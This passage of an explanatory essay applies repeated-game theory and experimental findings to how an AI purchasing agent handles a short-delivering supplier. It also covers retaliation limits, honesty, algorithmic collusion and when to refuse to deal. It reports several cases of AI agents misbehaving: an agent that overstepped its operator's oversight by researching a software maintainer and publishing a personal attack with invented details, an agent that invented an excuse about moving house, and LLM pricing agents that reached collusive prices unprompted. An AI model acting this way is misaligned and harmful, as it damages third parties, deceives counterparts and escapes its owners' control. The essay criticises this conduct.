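| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.2 | Alternating retaliation until one side forgives | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Buyer retaliates once, then normal trade | 28.8 | 29.3 |
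| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect once, then normal trade | 25.2 | 30.2 |

The supplier's column also shows whether the rule deters cheating, since a supplier that ships short on purpose earns the same as one that does so by accident. The supplier gains by cheating wherever its total is above 30. That rules out always cooperating, and it narrowly rules out win-stay, lose-shift. A supplier that ships short every time does even better against win-stay, lose-shift, because the buyer still pays on every second order.

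Contrite tit-for-tat does best for the buyer among the rules that deter cheating. The supplier knows it was at fault, so it delivers in full while the buyer retaliates once, and then both cooperate again. But this only works if both sides agree on who was at fault. If the supplier sent 1,000 boxes and the buyer's warehouse miscounted, the buyer retaliates for a defection that never happened. The supplier sees the retaliation as unprovoked and retaliates in turn, and the two then alternate retaliations as they would under tit-for-tat.

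### How much to forgive

Under generous tit-for-tat, the two sides can end a dispute without agreeing on who started it, because it ends the first time either side forgives. A higher probability of forgiving (g) ends disputes sooner, but if g is too high, cheating becomes profitable.

Write T for the payoff from defecting alone (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0). A patient supplier that ships short once gains T − R, or 2. The buyer retaliates on the next order with probability 1 − g, which costs the supplier R − S, or 3, if it has gone back to full deliveries. Cheating once gains nothing if

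(1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R

which means g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

A supplier could also ship short every time. It would then earn T whenever the buyer forgave it and P otherwise, for an average of P + g(T − P). That is no better than honest trade if g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2. The most forgiveness that deters both kinds of cheating is the smaller of the two limits:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3

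Per Molander derived this limit in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985), assuming that the relationship will almost certainly continue. If the chance of another order is δ, the first limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9. The table above therefore uses 0.2. At δ = 2/3 the limit falls to zero, so a buyer that expects only a few more orders can't safely forgive at random at all.

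A generous version of tit-for-tat, with g of about 0.33, also did well when Knight and colleagues added it and other later strategies to those in Axelrod's tournament. It came third, one place ahead of plain tit-for-tat.

A purchasing agent does not need to decide at random whether to retaliate against a supplier. It could retaliate every time, but in a way that costs the supplier 20 per cent less than full retaliation. This would deter a single defection equally well and be much easier for the supplier to understand.

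### Who exploits generosity

A buyer that always pays gives a supplier a reason to ship short every month, though the shortfall would be obvious from the deliveries. A subtler supplier ships in full often enough to keep the buyer paying, and takes most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how to do this with a rule based only on what happened in the previous order.

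In one of their examples, the supplier chooses its next move with these probabilities:

| Last order | Chance that the supplier delivers in full next time |
|---|---|
| Full delivery, buyer paid | 11/13 |
| Full delivery, buyer reversed the payment | 1/2 |
| Short delivery, buyer paid | 7/26 |
| Short delivery, buyer reversed the payment | 0 |

Whatever the buyer does, the two long-run averages then satisfy

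supplier's average − 1 = 3 × (buyer's average − 1)

Both sides get at least the 1 point they would earn from mutual defection, and the supplier's gain above that is always three times the buyer's. The buyer earns most by paying every time. The supplier then delivers 7 of 11 orders in full and averages 3.73 points, while the buyer averages 1.91. Press and Dyson call this extortion. They argue that a player that only adjusts its own behaviour to earn more will end up giving in. A player that realises the extortioner might back down can refuse, as in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects it.

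How well extortion pays depends on the buyer's rule. These are the long-run averages against the supplier above.

| Buyer's rule | Supplier's average | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.2 | 2.13 | 1.38 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The supplier could have earned 3 from either of the last two buyers by dealing honestly. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, study buyers like these in general. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner facing it earns less the more it demands, so the extortioner's best reply is a fair split. Holding firm lowers the buyer's own payoff, though, and it helps only if the supplier can change its strategy. If the supplier's rule is fixed, both sides end up worse off.

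Extortion also fares badly in models where successful strategies spread. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution, although it can help cooperation get started. Two extortioners who meet each earn a payoff of only 1. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), generous strategies took over in all but the smallest populations.

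People tend to resist extortion, even when resisting lowers their own earnings. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds against either an extortionate or a generous program, without being told that it was a program. Both types gave the students a similar financial incentive to cooperate. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played. But students cooperated with them only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones.

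That resistance may be weaker against a known machine. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people knew they were playing a computer and had longer to learn. They ended up cooperating about equally with extortionate and generous strategies, and extortion earned more. Unequal power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a partner replaced. Those who used extortion earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who did not. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people succeeded at extortion only in games where giving in to it could be part of a stable outcome, and that cooperation collapsed in the other games.

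So a purchasing agent should not rely on a human sense of unfairness to protect it, and it may not spot extortion in any single order. Each short delivery from the supplier above looks like an ordinary lapse between good months. The pattern is visible in the totals, because a buyer that has paid for 11 orders and received 7 in full is getting much less than its share.

### What people do when mistakes are common

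Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle noise. They had 384 participants in a laboratory at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most sessions, each chosen move had a 1/8 chance of flipping to its opposite. Players knew this, but they saw only the move their partner made, not the one their partner had chosen. The benefit of cooperating to the partner was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost to the player.

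Noise made people slower to retaliate. At the highest ratio, players kept cooperating after their partner's first defection 42 per cent of the time when there were no errors, 77 per cent when errors flipped one move in 16, and 66 per cent when they flipped one in eight. Players who had retaliated went back to cooperating on the next move 19, 47 and 32 per cent of the time in the same three conditions. Many said afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt.

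Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which rules people were using and simulated how much each rule would earn against that mixture. The results below are in points per game, at an error rate of 1/8. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row.

| Rule | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1.3 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 28.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
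| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Permanent punishment | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.7 | 6.3 | 12.1 | 25.4 |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |

When cooperation was worth little, defecting earned the most, and players cooperated only 32 per cent of the time. When it was worth more, they cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time, and rules that waited for a second or third defection before retaliating did very well. Nobody seems to have used win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy popular among theorists. Even when cooperation was worth the most, 23 per cent of players always defected and earned about 30 per cent less than they would have with tit-for-two-tats. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that these players rarely tried cooperating and so never learned that it would have earned them more.

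A player can exploit patient rules such as tit-for-two-tats by alternating between defecting and cooperating. It never defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never retaliates. Hardly anyone in the experiment tried this, but a sales agent that searches for profitable behaviour might well find it. The buyer can prevent this by counting defections over the last several orders, whether or not they were consecutive.

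The experiment seems solid, since Camerer and colleagues replicated it successfully in 2016, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. But the experiment tested people playing for small sums, and language models may behave differently in the same games.

### Promises, apologies and lies

The players in that experiment couldn't talk to each other, but a supplier that has shipped less than was ordered will usually say something about it. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) measured how much such statements help restore trust.

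The 262 participants, most of them aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a trust game with what they believed was a single partner. In each round they could keep $6 or pass it to the partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The experimenters scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Before the first two rounds, the partner falsely promised half of the participants to return $12. Before the third round, the partner sent each participant an apology, a promise to return $9 in every remaining round, both, or neither.

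Trust recovered well if the partner had merely been selfish, and a promise sped up the recovery. The promise raised the chance that a participant would pass the money by 58 percentage points in the third round but only 7 points in the sixth, because by then the partner's good behaviour had also convinced participants who had received no promise. The apology had no clear effect on its own.

Lying did more lasting damage than selfish behaviour alone. Among participants who received no later message, those whom the partner had deceived were 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in the sixth round than those who had seen the same selfish behaviour without the lies. A new promise hardly helped at first, raising the passing rate in the third round by about 7 percentage points. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust never fully recovers after deception, but they base this partly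 on a curve they extended beyond the seventh round.

The poor result for apologies may be specific to this apology, which offered neither an explanation nor any money back. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Gibson, Bottom and Murnighan in which apologies and offers of penance did restore cooperation. Between AI agents, bare apologies deserve even less weight than they did here, because a language model can produce any number of them for free, while a refund costs the supplier money.

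The set-up also made recovery easier than it is in trade. Participants learned what their partner would have returned even when they kept the money themselves, so they saw all of the partner's good behavior. A buyer that stops ordering sees no further deliveries, good or bad.

### Favours owed and repaid

Repeated dealings also let two parties make trades that would be impossible in a single deal. Suppose in April the buyer urgently needs its boxes two days early, which is worth £300 to the buyer and costs the supplier £100. In June the supplier wants to deliver a week late, which is worth £250 to the supplier and costs the buyer £80. Neither side would accept its cost without getting something in return, but if both agree, the buyer gains £220 over the two months and the supplier gains £150.

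In *An Effective Conversation Tactic for Creating Value over Repeated Negotiations* (2015), Johnathan Mell, Gale Lucas and Jonathan Gratch describe a conversational agent they built to trade favours with people and keep a ledger of what each side owed. People who negotiated with it several times found more deals that couldn't be improved for one side without hurting the other. When the agent asked for a favour early on, this helped them find joint gains later, even if it never repaid the favour. But the versions of the agent that kept their word and returned favours earned the most for themselves.

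Mell, Gratch and colleagues later ran competitions in which researchers entered agents to negotiate with people. In the second, described in *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff* (2019), each agent negotiated with the same person several times, so hard bargaining in one round could make the next more difficult. The best-performing agent exchanged favours across negotiations. Agents could also take more than their share and still be well liked, as long as the person didn't notice that a better deal for both had been available. A pleasant manner in the supplier's agent is therefore weak evidence that its prices are fair.

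A favour is a small loan without a contract, and the purchasing agent can treat it as one. It makes sense to grant a favour if

δ × trust × value of the return favour > cost of the favour

With δ at 0.9 and a trust score of 0.75, a return favour worth £100 justifies a cost of up to £67.50. The agent should record what each side gave and anything they agreed it would get in return. Otherwise it may treat the supplier as a defector for giving nothing in return for what the supplier thought was a gift. δ falls towards the end of a contract, so the agent should then limit unreturned favours more tightly.

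### What to do about the missing boxes

No single rule above fits the March delivery, but the purchasing agent can combine the best parts of several because, unlike players in the basic game, it can talk to the supplier, claim its money back and adjust its terms in small steps.

1. **Ask.** The agent sends the supplier its count and the delivery note, asks what happened, and asks its own warehouse to count again. It makes no accusation. This costs almost nothing, and it is the best protection against the kind of dispute in which each side thinks the other started it.

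2. **Allow for error.** Whatever the cause, the agent claims the 100 boxes or £400, because the firm has paid for them. It adds no penalty for a first shortfall in twelve orders. If honest suppliers fail on 2 per cent of orders, only about 2 per cent of them will have a second failure within twelve. If they fail on 10 per cent, about a third of them will, and the firm should allow two.

3. **Respond in proportion.** Beyond that allowance, repayment alone is too little, because a supplier that only has to give back what the buyer catches still profits from what the buyer misses. If cheating brings in G and the buyer catches it with probability d, the supplier should repay G and lose at least G(1 − d)/d more. With £400 at stake, that is £100 if the warehouse catches four shortfalls in five, and £400 if it catches half. The loss could come from smaller orders or less convenient terms, within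 whatever limits the firm has set on retaliation.

4. **State the way back.** The agent tells the supplier exactly what will restore normal terms, for example: "Replace the boxes or refund £400. We will pay for the next two orders after counting them, and prepay again from the third if both are complete." With the error rates used earlier for honest and other suppliers, two full deliveries more than make up for one short one. If the supplier lied about the cause, the agent should ask for more than two.

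5. **Restore terms.** Once the supplier has met the conditions, prepayment resumes without further argument. The March entry stays on file until its review date, but the agent doesn't raise it again unless there is another shortfall.

The supplier's explanation conflicts with its delivery note, which could be due to a lie or a clerical error. The second step applies in either case until someone finds out which it was. If the missing pallet turns up in the buyer's own warehouse, the buyer is at fault. Its agent should then withdraw the claim, return any refund, and accept stricter terms for a while without retaliating if the supplier asks for them.

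Because this policy excuses one theft a year, a supplier that understood it could ship short every month until the buyer first caught it. With a warehouse that catches four shortfalls in five, the supplier could expect to keep about £100 a year. A strict reciprocator would object to this, but the firm loses its £80 discount every month that it refuses to prepay, so punishing an honest supplier for two months costs £160. The strict reciprocator would be right if honest mistakes were very rare in this trade or the warehouse missed most shortfalls.

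The third step will sometimes hurt a supplier that has only been unlucky, so someone who favours unconditional cooperation would object to it. In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, always cooperating earned only 5 per cent less than tit-for-two-tats when cooperation was most valuable, but about 20 per cent less when b was only twice c. Even those results depended on most other players being willing to retaliate, which made defection unprofitable. The objection is much stronger if the firm always pays after counting the boxes, because the agent can then correct the invoice and carry on as before.

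## What an agent may do in retaliation, and who decides

The plan for the missing boxes lets the purchasing agent impose a loss on a supplier that fails too often, within limits set by the firm. A small firm that has just started using an agent has probably set no limits. The language model then chooses between responses such as a polite email and an angry public post, and at least one agent has published such a post.

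### Seven responses, from mild to severe

The purchasing agent could use any of these responses except the lost discount, which applies only when the agent works for a shop and the counterpart is a customer.

| Response | What it protects | Can the firm undo it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint: a private message with the count and a request for the missing boxes or £400 | The firm's claim | Yes, with an apology | The agent |
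| Prepayment withdrawn | The money for the next order | Yes, from the following order | The agent, unless the contract requires prepayment |
| Tighter terms, such as smaller orders or a deposit | Part of what another failure would cost | Mostly, though the supplier may have sold the capacity to someone else | The agent up to a written limit, then the owner |
| Lost discount, such as ending a customer's 5 per cent off | Nothing directly | Yes, by paying back the difference | The owner, or a published rule |
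| Claim for compensation beyond the refund | Further losses, such as a day's missed sales | The claim, yes. The ill feeling may remain | The owner |
| Public report | Other buyers | Hardly, because copies outlive a correction | The owner |
| Deliberate harm, such as fake orders or leaked secrets | Nothing | No | Nobody |

An agent can reasonably act alone when a step is private, easy to reverse and within the contract. These criteria are only a rough guide to how much harm a step could do, though. If the firm buys 60 per cent of a small supplier's output, halving its orders could ruin the supplier, which is far worse than a bad review. The written limit on what the agent may do alone should therefore include a sum in pounds as well as a list of permitted responses.

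The owner can't authorise deliberate harm either. Fake orders would hurt the supplier without recovering any boxes, and many such acts are illegal. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties, and a supplier that has cheated is still a third party.

### Protection and punishment

Paying only after the count is a form of protection. It leaves the supplier waiting for its money, but the firm would want these terms even if the supplier's only fault were a bad stock system. A shop that ends a customer's discount after a false refund claim is punishing the customer, because ending the discount helps the shop only if the customer minds losing it and behaves better as a result.

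A firm that protects itself against cheating often deters it too, because the counterpart no longer gains by cheating. The firm then doesn't need to add a penalty. It needs punishment mainly where it can't protect itself, such as when it relies on a supplier's promise to serve it first in a shortage.

In the repeated-game calculations, the threat of punishment deters cheating because the supplier knows the buyer's rule. A real sales agent may not know the rule, so if the buyer cuts its monthly order from 1,000 boxes to 800, the agent may conclude that the buyer's business is slow.

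*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that pricing programs could learn from unexplained punishment. They punished each other's price cuts for a limited time, which kept prices high. But they typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle into this behaviour. At one order a month, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 8,000 years. A sales agent built on a language model can respond to a punishment after one order, provided the buyer tells it the reason.

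Punishment can also cost more than it saves. In the earlier example, 56 per cent of suppliers with a single short delivery were honest. Suppose punishing one of the other 44 per cent has a 50 per cent chance of preventing another £400 shortfall. Punishing every supplier with a single short delivery would then save about £88 per supplier on average (0.44 × 0.5 × £400). Suppose also that the next-best supplier charges 3 per cent more, or £120 an order. With a continuation probability of 0.9, the firm expects nine more orders, so driving away an honest supplier costs it £1,080. Punishment loses money if more than about one honest supplier in seven would take offence and leave.

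Only 16 per cent of suppliers that deliver short twice are honest. Punishing these suppliers would roughly break even if all the honest ones left. This supports allowing for a first failure, though the result depends on a guess about what the supplier is worth to the firm.

### Whose relationship it is

The owner can make a better guess than the agent. The owner may know things that aren't in the delivery record, for example that the supplier opened its warehouse on a Sunday to help the firm through a strike, or that the two families are friends. An owner might also let £400 go to avoid a quarrel.

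*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) analyzes AI agents using the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies what goes wrong when one party acts for another. Problems often arise because each party knows things the other doesn't. Here the agent has the delivery figures, while the owner knows what the relationship is worth and has to live with the consequences of a dispute.

*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which agents acted for people without consulting them. Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee then got a $100 budget and a Claude agent with custom instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the market and used one for the real exchange of goods, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.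 One agent bought its owner the same snowboard the owner already had, a mistake it would have avoided by asking the owner first. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend deploying agents this way.

Some participants cared more about their colleagues than about price. One said it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while a different participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and this accounted for nearly all of the difference.

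An owner who asks for gentle bargaining may therefore give up very little. The evidence is thin, because the participants were volunteers from one company and every agent was a Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected their agents' results. *Project Deal* did not test memory across sessions, so it can't show whether a hard bargainer would have got worse terms from the same colleague next time.

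The choice of model made a clearer difference. For the same item, a seller represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than one represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. An owner's sense of whether a supplier has been fair is therefore weak evidence for deciding how to treat that supplier.

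Asking the owner about every shortfall would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so the owner should write down standing instructions. These might let the agent tighten terms with any supplier by up to £100 a month, but require it to phone the owner before doing anything to one of the firm's oldest partners. While it waits for an answer, the agent can take a reversible step, such as paying for the April order on delivery. If the owner then decides not to pursue the £400, the agent can say that it disagrees, but should drop the claim. Askell and colleagues similarly ask Claude to respect users' decisions about matters within their own purview.

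### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that the agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information, and published a post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

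Shambaugh had promised the agent nothing, so rejecting its code was not a defection that called for retaliation. The attack could hardly have achieved its aim, either. Shambaugh explained in a second post that the maintainers later decided the speed improvement was too fragile to include, whoever wrote it.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published parts of the operator's account. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent passed on the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it only that "you should act more professional". The file that defined the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down", but also a rule against being "an asshole" and a preference for "charm over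 cruelty". Nothing in the published file required the agent to ask before it posted about a named person, and an operator who tells an agent to handle replies by itself probably has only routine messages in mind.

The operator remains unidentified and could be lying. In the activity records that Shambaugh examined, the agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of day-and-night work. This suggests that software was doing the work, but it can't show who had the idea for the attack. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

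Press coverage adds little independent confirmation. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) is an opinion piece that gives the same sequence of events. Ars Technica took down its article, which contained quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

The agent apologised within the same 59 hours, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. Many of those readers may never see the apology. Similarly, if a purchasing agent publicly accused a supplier of theft and the missing pallet turned up the next day, many people who read the accusation might never see the correction.

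The agent also published lessons from the episode, including "Fight back" and the claim that a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy. Its personality file included an instruction to treat its files as its memory and keep them up to date. An agent that saved a lesson like "Fight back" in those files would carry one grievance into its dealings with every later maintainer. Entries in a conduct record are safer because each describes what a particular counterpart did, and the agent has no reason to apply it to anyone else.

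### Honesty towards a dishonest counterpart

Suppose the supplier made up its story about a pallet left at the depot. That would not justify the purchasing agent in lying back, whether by claiming that 300 boxes were missing or by inventing a cheaper offer from a competitor. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be honest with the other side in a negotiation however that side behaves.

There are also practical reasons not to invent a shortfall in retaliation. The agent may be wrong that the counterpart lied, because the pallet could still turn up in the buyer's warehouse. And if a marketplace or court catches the firm in one invented shortfall, it has good reason to doubt every other entry in the firm's records, including the true ones.

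Honesty also rules out the retaliation in the simple model of the monthly order, where the buyer reverses the payment. With a real card, reversing the full £4,000 for non-delivery would mean telling the card company that the goods never came, when 900 boxes did. An honest agent can dispute only the £400. Its strongest response is therefore much milder than in the model, so the firm has to rely more on its payment terms.

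The agent can still bargain firmly. It can keep the firm's maximum price private, decline to answer questions, and tell the supplier that its explanation contradicts the delivery note. It should threaten only what it has the authority and the intention to do. "We will report this to the marketplace" is a bluff if the owner hasn't agreed to a report.

Over years of monthly orders, a supplier has reason to take a buyer's warnings seriously if the buyer has always meant them, and the buyer may then rarely need to carry one out. Many negotiators would object that bluffing is a normal part of business and that an agent that never bluffs will get worse deals. They may be right about a single sale.

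An agent can also say false things without meaning to retaliate. In *Project Deal*, one agent excused a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the role of a person chatting online. An invented date or quantity in a complaint would do more damage, so the firm's software should check each figure against the March entry before the message goes out.

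### When the counterpart is a competitor

A buyer can protect itself from a supplier that cheats by punishing defections and then forgiving them. Between competitors, the same behaviour can hold together a cartel, a group of firms that keep prices high by agreeing not to compete.

The payoffs from the monthly order fit two box suppliers that each choose between a high and a low price. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. "Cooperation" here means charging high prices, which customers such as the small firm pay. If a supplier answers each price cut with one cut of its own and then returns to the high price, its rival gains nothing by undercutting it once, provided δ is at least 2/3. The suppliers have to forgive as well as punish, because otherwise the first misread discount would end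 the cartel.

Calvano and colleagues gave an early demonstration that software can learn such an arrangement without instructions. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price, given the recent prices of all the firms. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. After each round, it updates one estimate:

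new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × value of the next situation)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. The weight on profit one round later is δ, and the value of the next situation is its highest estimate in the table.

With the two suppliers' payoffs and δ at 0.9, steady high prices are worth 30. Suppose a program starts with an estimate of 31 for undercutting its rival. Undercutting earns it 5, but the rival then retaliates once, so the next situation is worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. The part of the formula in brackets comes to 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3. If α is 0.1, the estimate falls from 31 to 30.83. After nine such attempts it is below 30, and the program chooses the high price.

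The programs chose among many prices and had to learn how to punish as well as when to avoid punishment. For each setting, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions in a simulated market, usually with two firms, and let the programs play until their behaviour settled. Although the programs could not communicate, they typically ended up charging somewhat less than a monopolist would, but much more than competing firms would. If one cut its price, its rival punished it for a limited period, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. With three or four firms, collusion was weaker but still substantial.

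Calvano and colleagues looked for punishment as well as high prices, because high prices alone would not have been good evidence of collusion. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak had found that Q-learning programs with no memory of past actions also kept prices up. Such programs can't punish anyone, so they may have failed to learn the most profitable strategy.

Language models don't need the long training that made Q-learning programs impractical. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors could exploit those programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

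Memory can help such agents coordinate. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided up a market for several goods, although they could not talk to each other. Models that can talk may agree on prices explicitly, as some have in a simulated competition called Vending-Bench Arena. *Institutional AI* also cites Affonso (2026), who found that online platforms and sellers can separately learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. A purchasing agent could therefore overpay even if nobody had agreed to overcharge it.

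It is less clear how often this would happen in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, prompts and data. Pricing software also has defenders. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, reports evidence that landlords' algorithms can make rents respond faster to the market, and so fall faster in a downturn. Fisher also mentions theoretical models in which cartel members with better forecasts are more tempted to cheat when they expect high demand.

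According to Calvano and colleagues, competition policy typically targets explicit agreements, so algorithms that raise prices without communicating may escape it. This gap may not protect a firm that uses language-model agents, because these agents can easily write to each other. A single message offering to stop undercutting a rival if the rival raises its price could turn parallel behaviour into an illegal agreement.

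The purchasing agent faces a version of this problem when it bids against another firm for the same weekly delivery slot. If the rival outbids it, the agent should not record a defection, because the rival owed it nothing. It should base its bids on what the slot is worth to its own firm. It should not push up the price of the next slot to punish the rival, then return to low bids once the rival does. If the rival's agent suggests taking turns, the purchasing agent should decline and tell the owner, who may need legal advice.

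## When to refuse to deal

Every step in the plan for the missing boxes kept the supplier as a trading partner. The purchasing agent can also refuse to deal with a counterpart at all, either temporarily or permanently.

Refusals differ mainly in how they end. The agent can turn down one deal, such as a half-price offer that requires payment today, and still place its usual monthly order. It can suspend dealings until a condition is met, such as the supplier settling the £400 claim. A permanent exclusion has no such condition, so it stays in force even if the supplier replaces its owner, staff and stock system. Ending a conversation with an abusive user is much narrower, because it closes one session and need not affect the user's orders, refunds or next conversation.

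### The refusal threshold

Let g be what the firm gains if the supplier honours a deal, and l what it loses if the supplier does not, both compared with the firm's best alternative. If t is the trust score, which the agent works out from past deliveries, the deal is worth t × g − (1 − t) × l on average. That is negative, and the agent should refuse, when

t < l/(g + l)

Suppose an order paid in advance brings the firm £200 more than buying elsewhere if the supplier delivers, and £800 less if it doesn't. The threshold is 800/1,000, or 0.8. In the earlier example, a supplier whose two short deliveries were its most recent scored 0.66. The agent should refuse to place this order with that supplier, because it would leave the firm £140 worse off on average than buying elsewhere.

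The threshold depends on the firm's alternatives to the supplier. If no other supplier could deliver this month, and the firm would miss £2,000 of profit without boxes, g becomes £2,000. The threshold then drops to 0.29 because refusing would cost the firm much more, even though the supplier is no more honest than before.

The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, states the same rule as a bet. A person should trust if p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G, where p is the chance that the other party proves trustworthy, L is the possible loss and G is the possible gain. A score of 0.66 gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, which is too low here because the possible loss is four times the gain. Coleman adds that p is often the least certain of the three, and that people look for information to move their estimate clearly above or below the threshold. An agent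 should likewise focus its research on suppliers close to the threshold, because another reference won't change the decision on one that scores 0.2.

### Better terms instead of refusal

James (2001) objects in *On the Reliability of Trusting* that in models like Coleman's, the dealings end when one party decides not to trust. Real firms can also monitor, insure or impose sanctions. The purchasing agent can change g and l by changing the terms, and the table shows how much difference this makes for the supplier with a score of 0.66.

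| Terms | Gain if honoured | Loss if not | Refuse below | Average result at 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full order, paid in advance | £200 | £800 | 0.80 | −£140 |
| Full order, paid on delivery | £200 | £100 | 0.33 | +£98 |
| Paid on delivery, without the £80 prepayment discount | £120 | £100 | 0.45 | +£45 |
| Paid in advance, with a £50 guarantee that repays £700 | £150 | £150 | 0.50 | +£48 |
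| A tenth of the order, paid in advance | £20 | £80 | 0.80 | −£14 |

If the firm pays on delivery, it can lose only the £100 it would cost to find boxes elsewhere at short notice. That lowers the threshold to 1/3, so the supplier becomes acceptable, and remains so even if the firm has to give up its discount.

These figures probably understate the benefit, because they hold the trust score fixed. In James's model, an agent who knows the principal is monitoring is more likely to do the work than one the principal simply trusts. Similarly, a supplier paid by the box has less reason to send fewer boxes than ordered. If paying by the box raised the chance of a full delivery to 0.8, the order would be worth £140 on average instead of £98.

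A guarantor can also make a deal possible. In one of Coleman's examples, a Norwegian shipowner phoned the London merchant bank Hambros, needing £200,000 within half an hour to get a ship released from an Amsterdam yard. An Amsterdam bank paid the yard within minutes, with no contract signed, because Hambros would cover the debt if the shipowner defaulted. Coleman distinguishes a guarantor from an adviser, who loses only credibility if the advice is wrong. A marketplace that refunds failed orders is a guarantor, whereas another buyer who recommends the supplier is only an adviser. The recommendation may raise t, but it doesn't change l.

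### When better terms are not enough

Payment terms protect the firm only against the kinds of cheating it anticipated. A fraudster looks for others, such as sending counterfeit goods that pass a count or placing a false invoice among the real ones. With a trust score of 0.05 and a gain of £200, the terms would have to limit the possible loss to about £10, and it's hard to be confident they will when the other side is looking for a way round them. A forged delivery note might justify a score that low, but one short delivery is nowhere near enough.

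The agent should also refuse to give in to threats, because giving in shows the counterpart that threats work. If the supplier threatens to publish the firm's customer list unless the firm orders more boxes, the agent should decline to order them on any terms and tell the owner, who may want to call the police. It shouldn't treat every unwelcome warning this way, though. A supplier that says it will stop deliveries until the firm pays an overdue invoice is only protecting itself.

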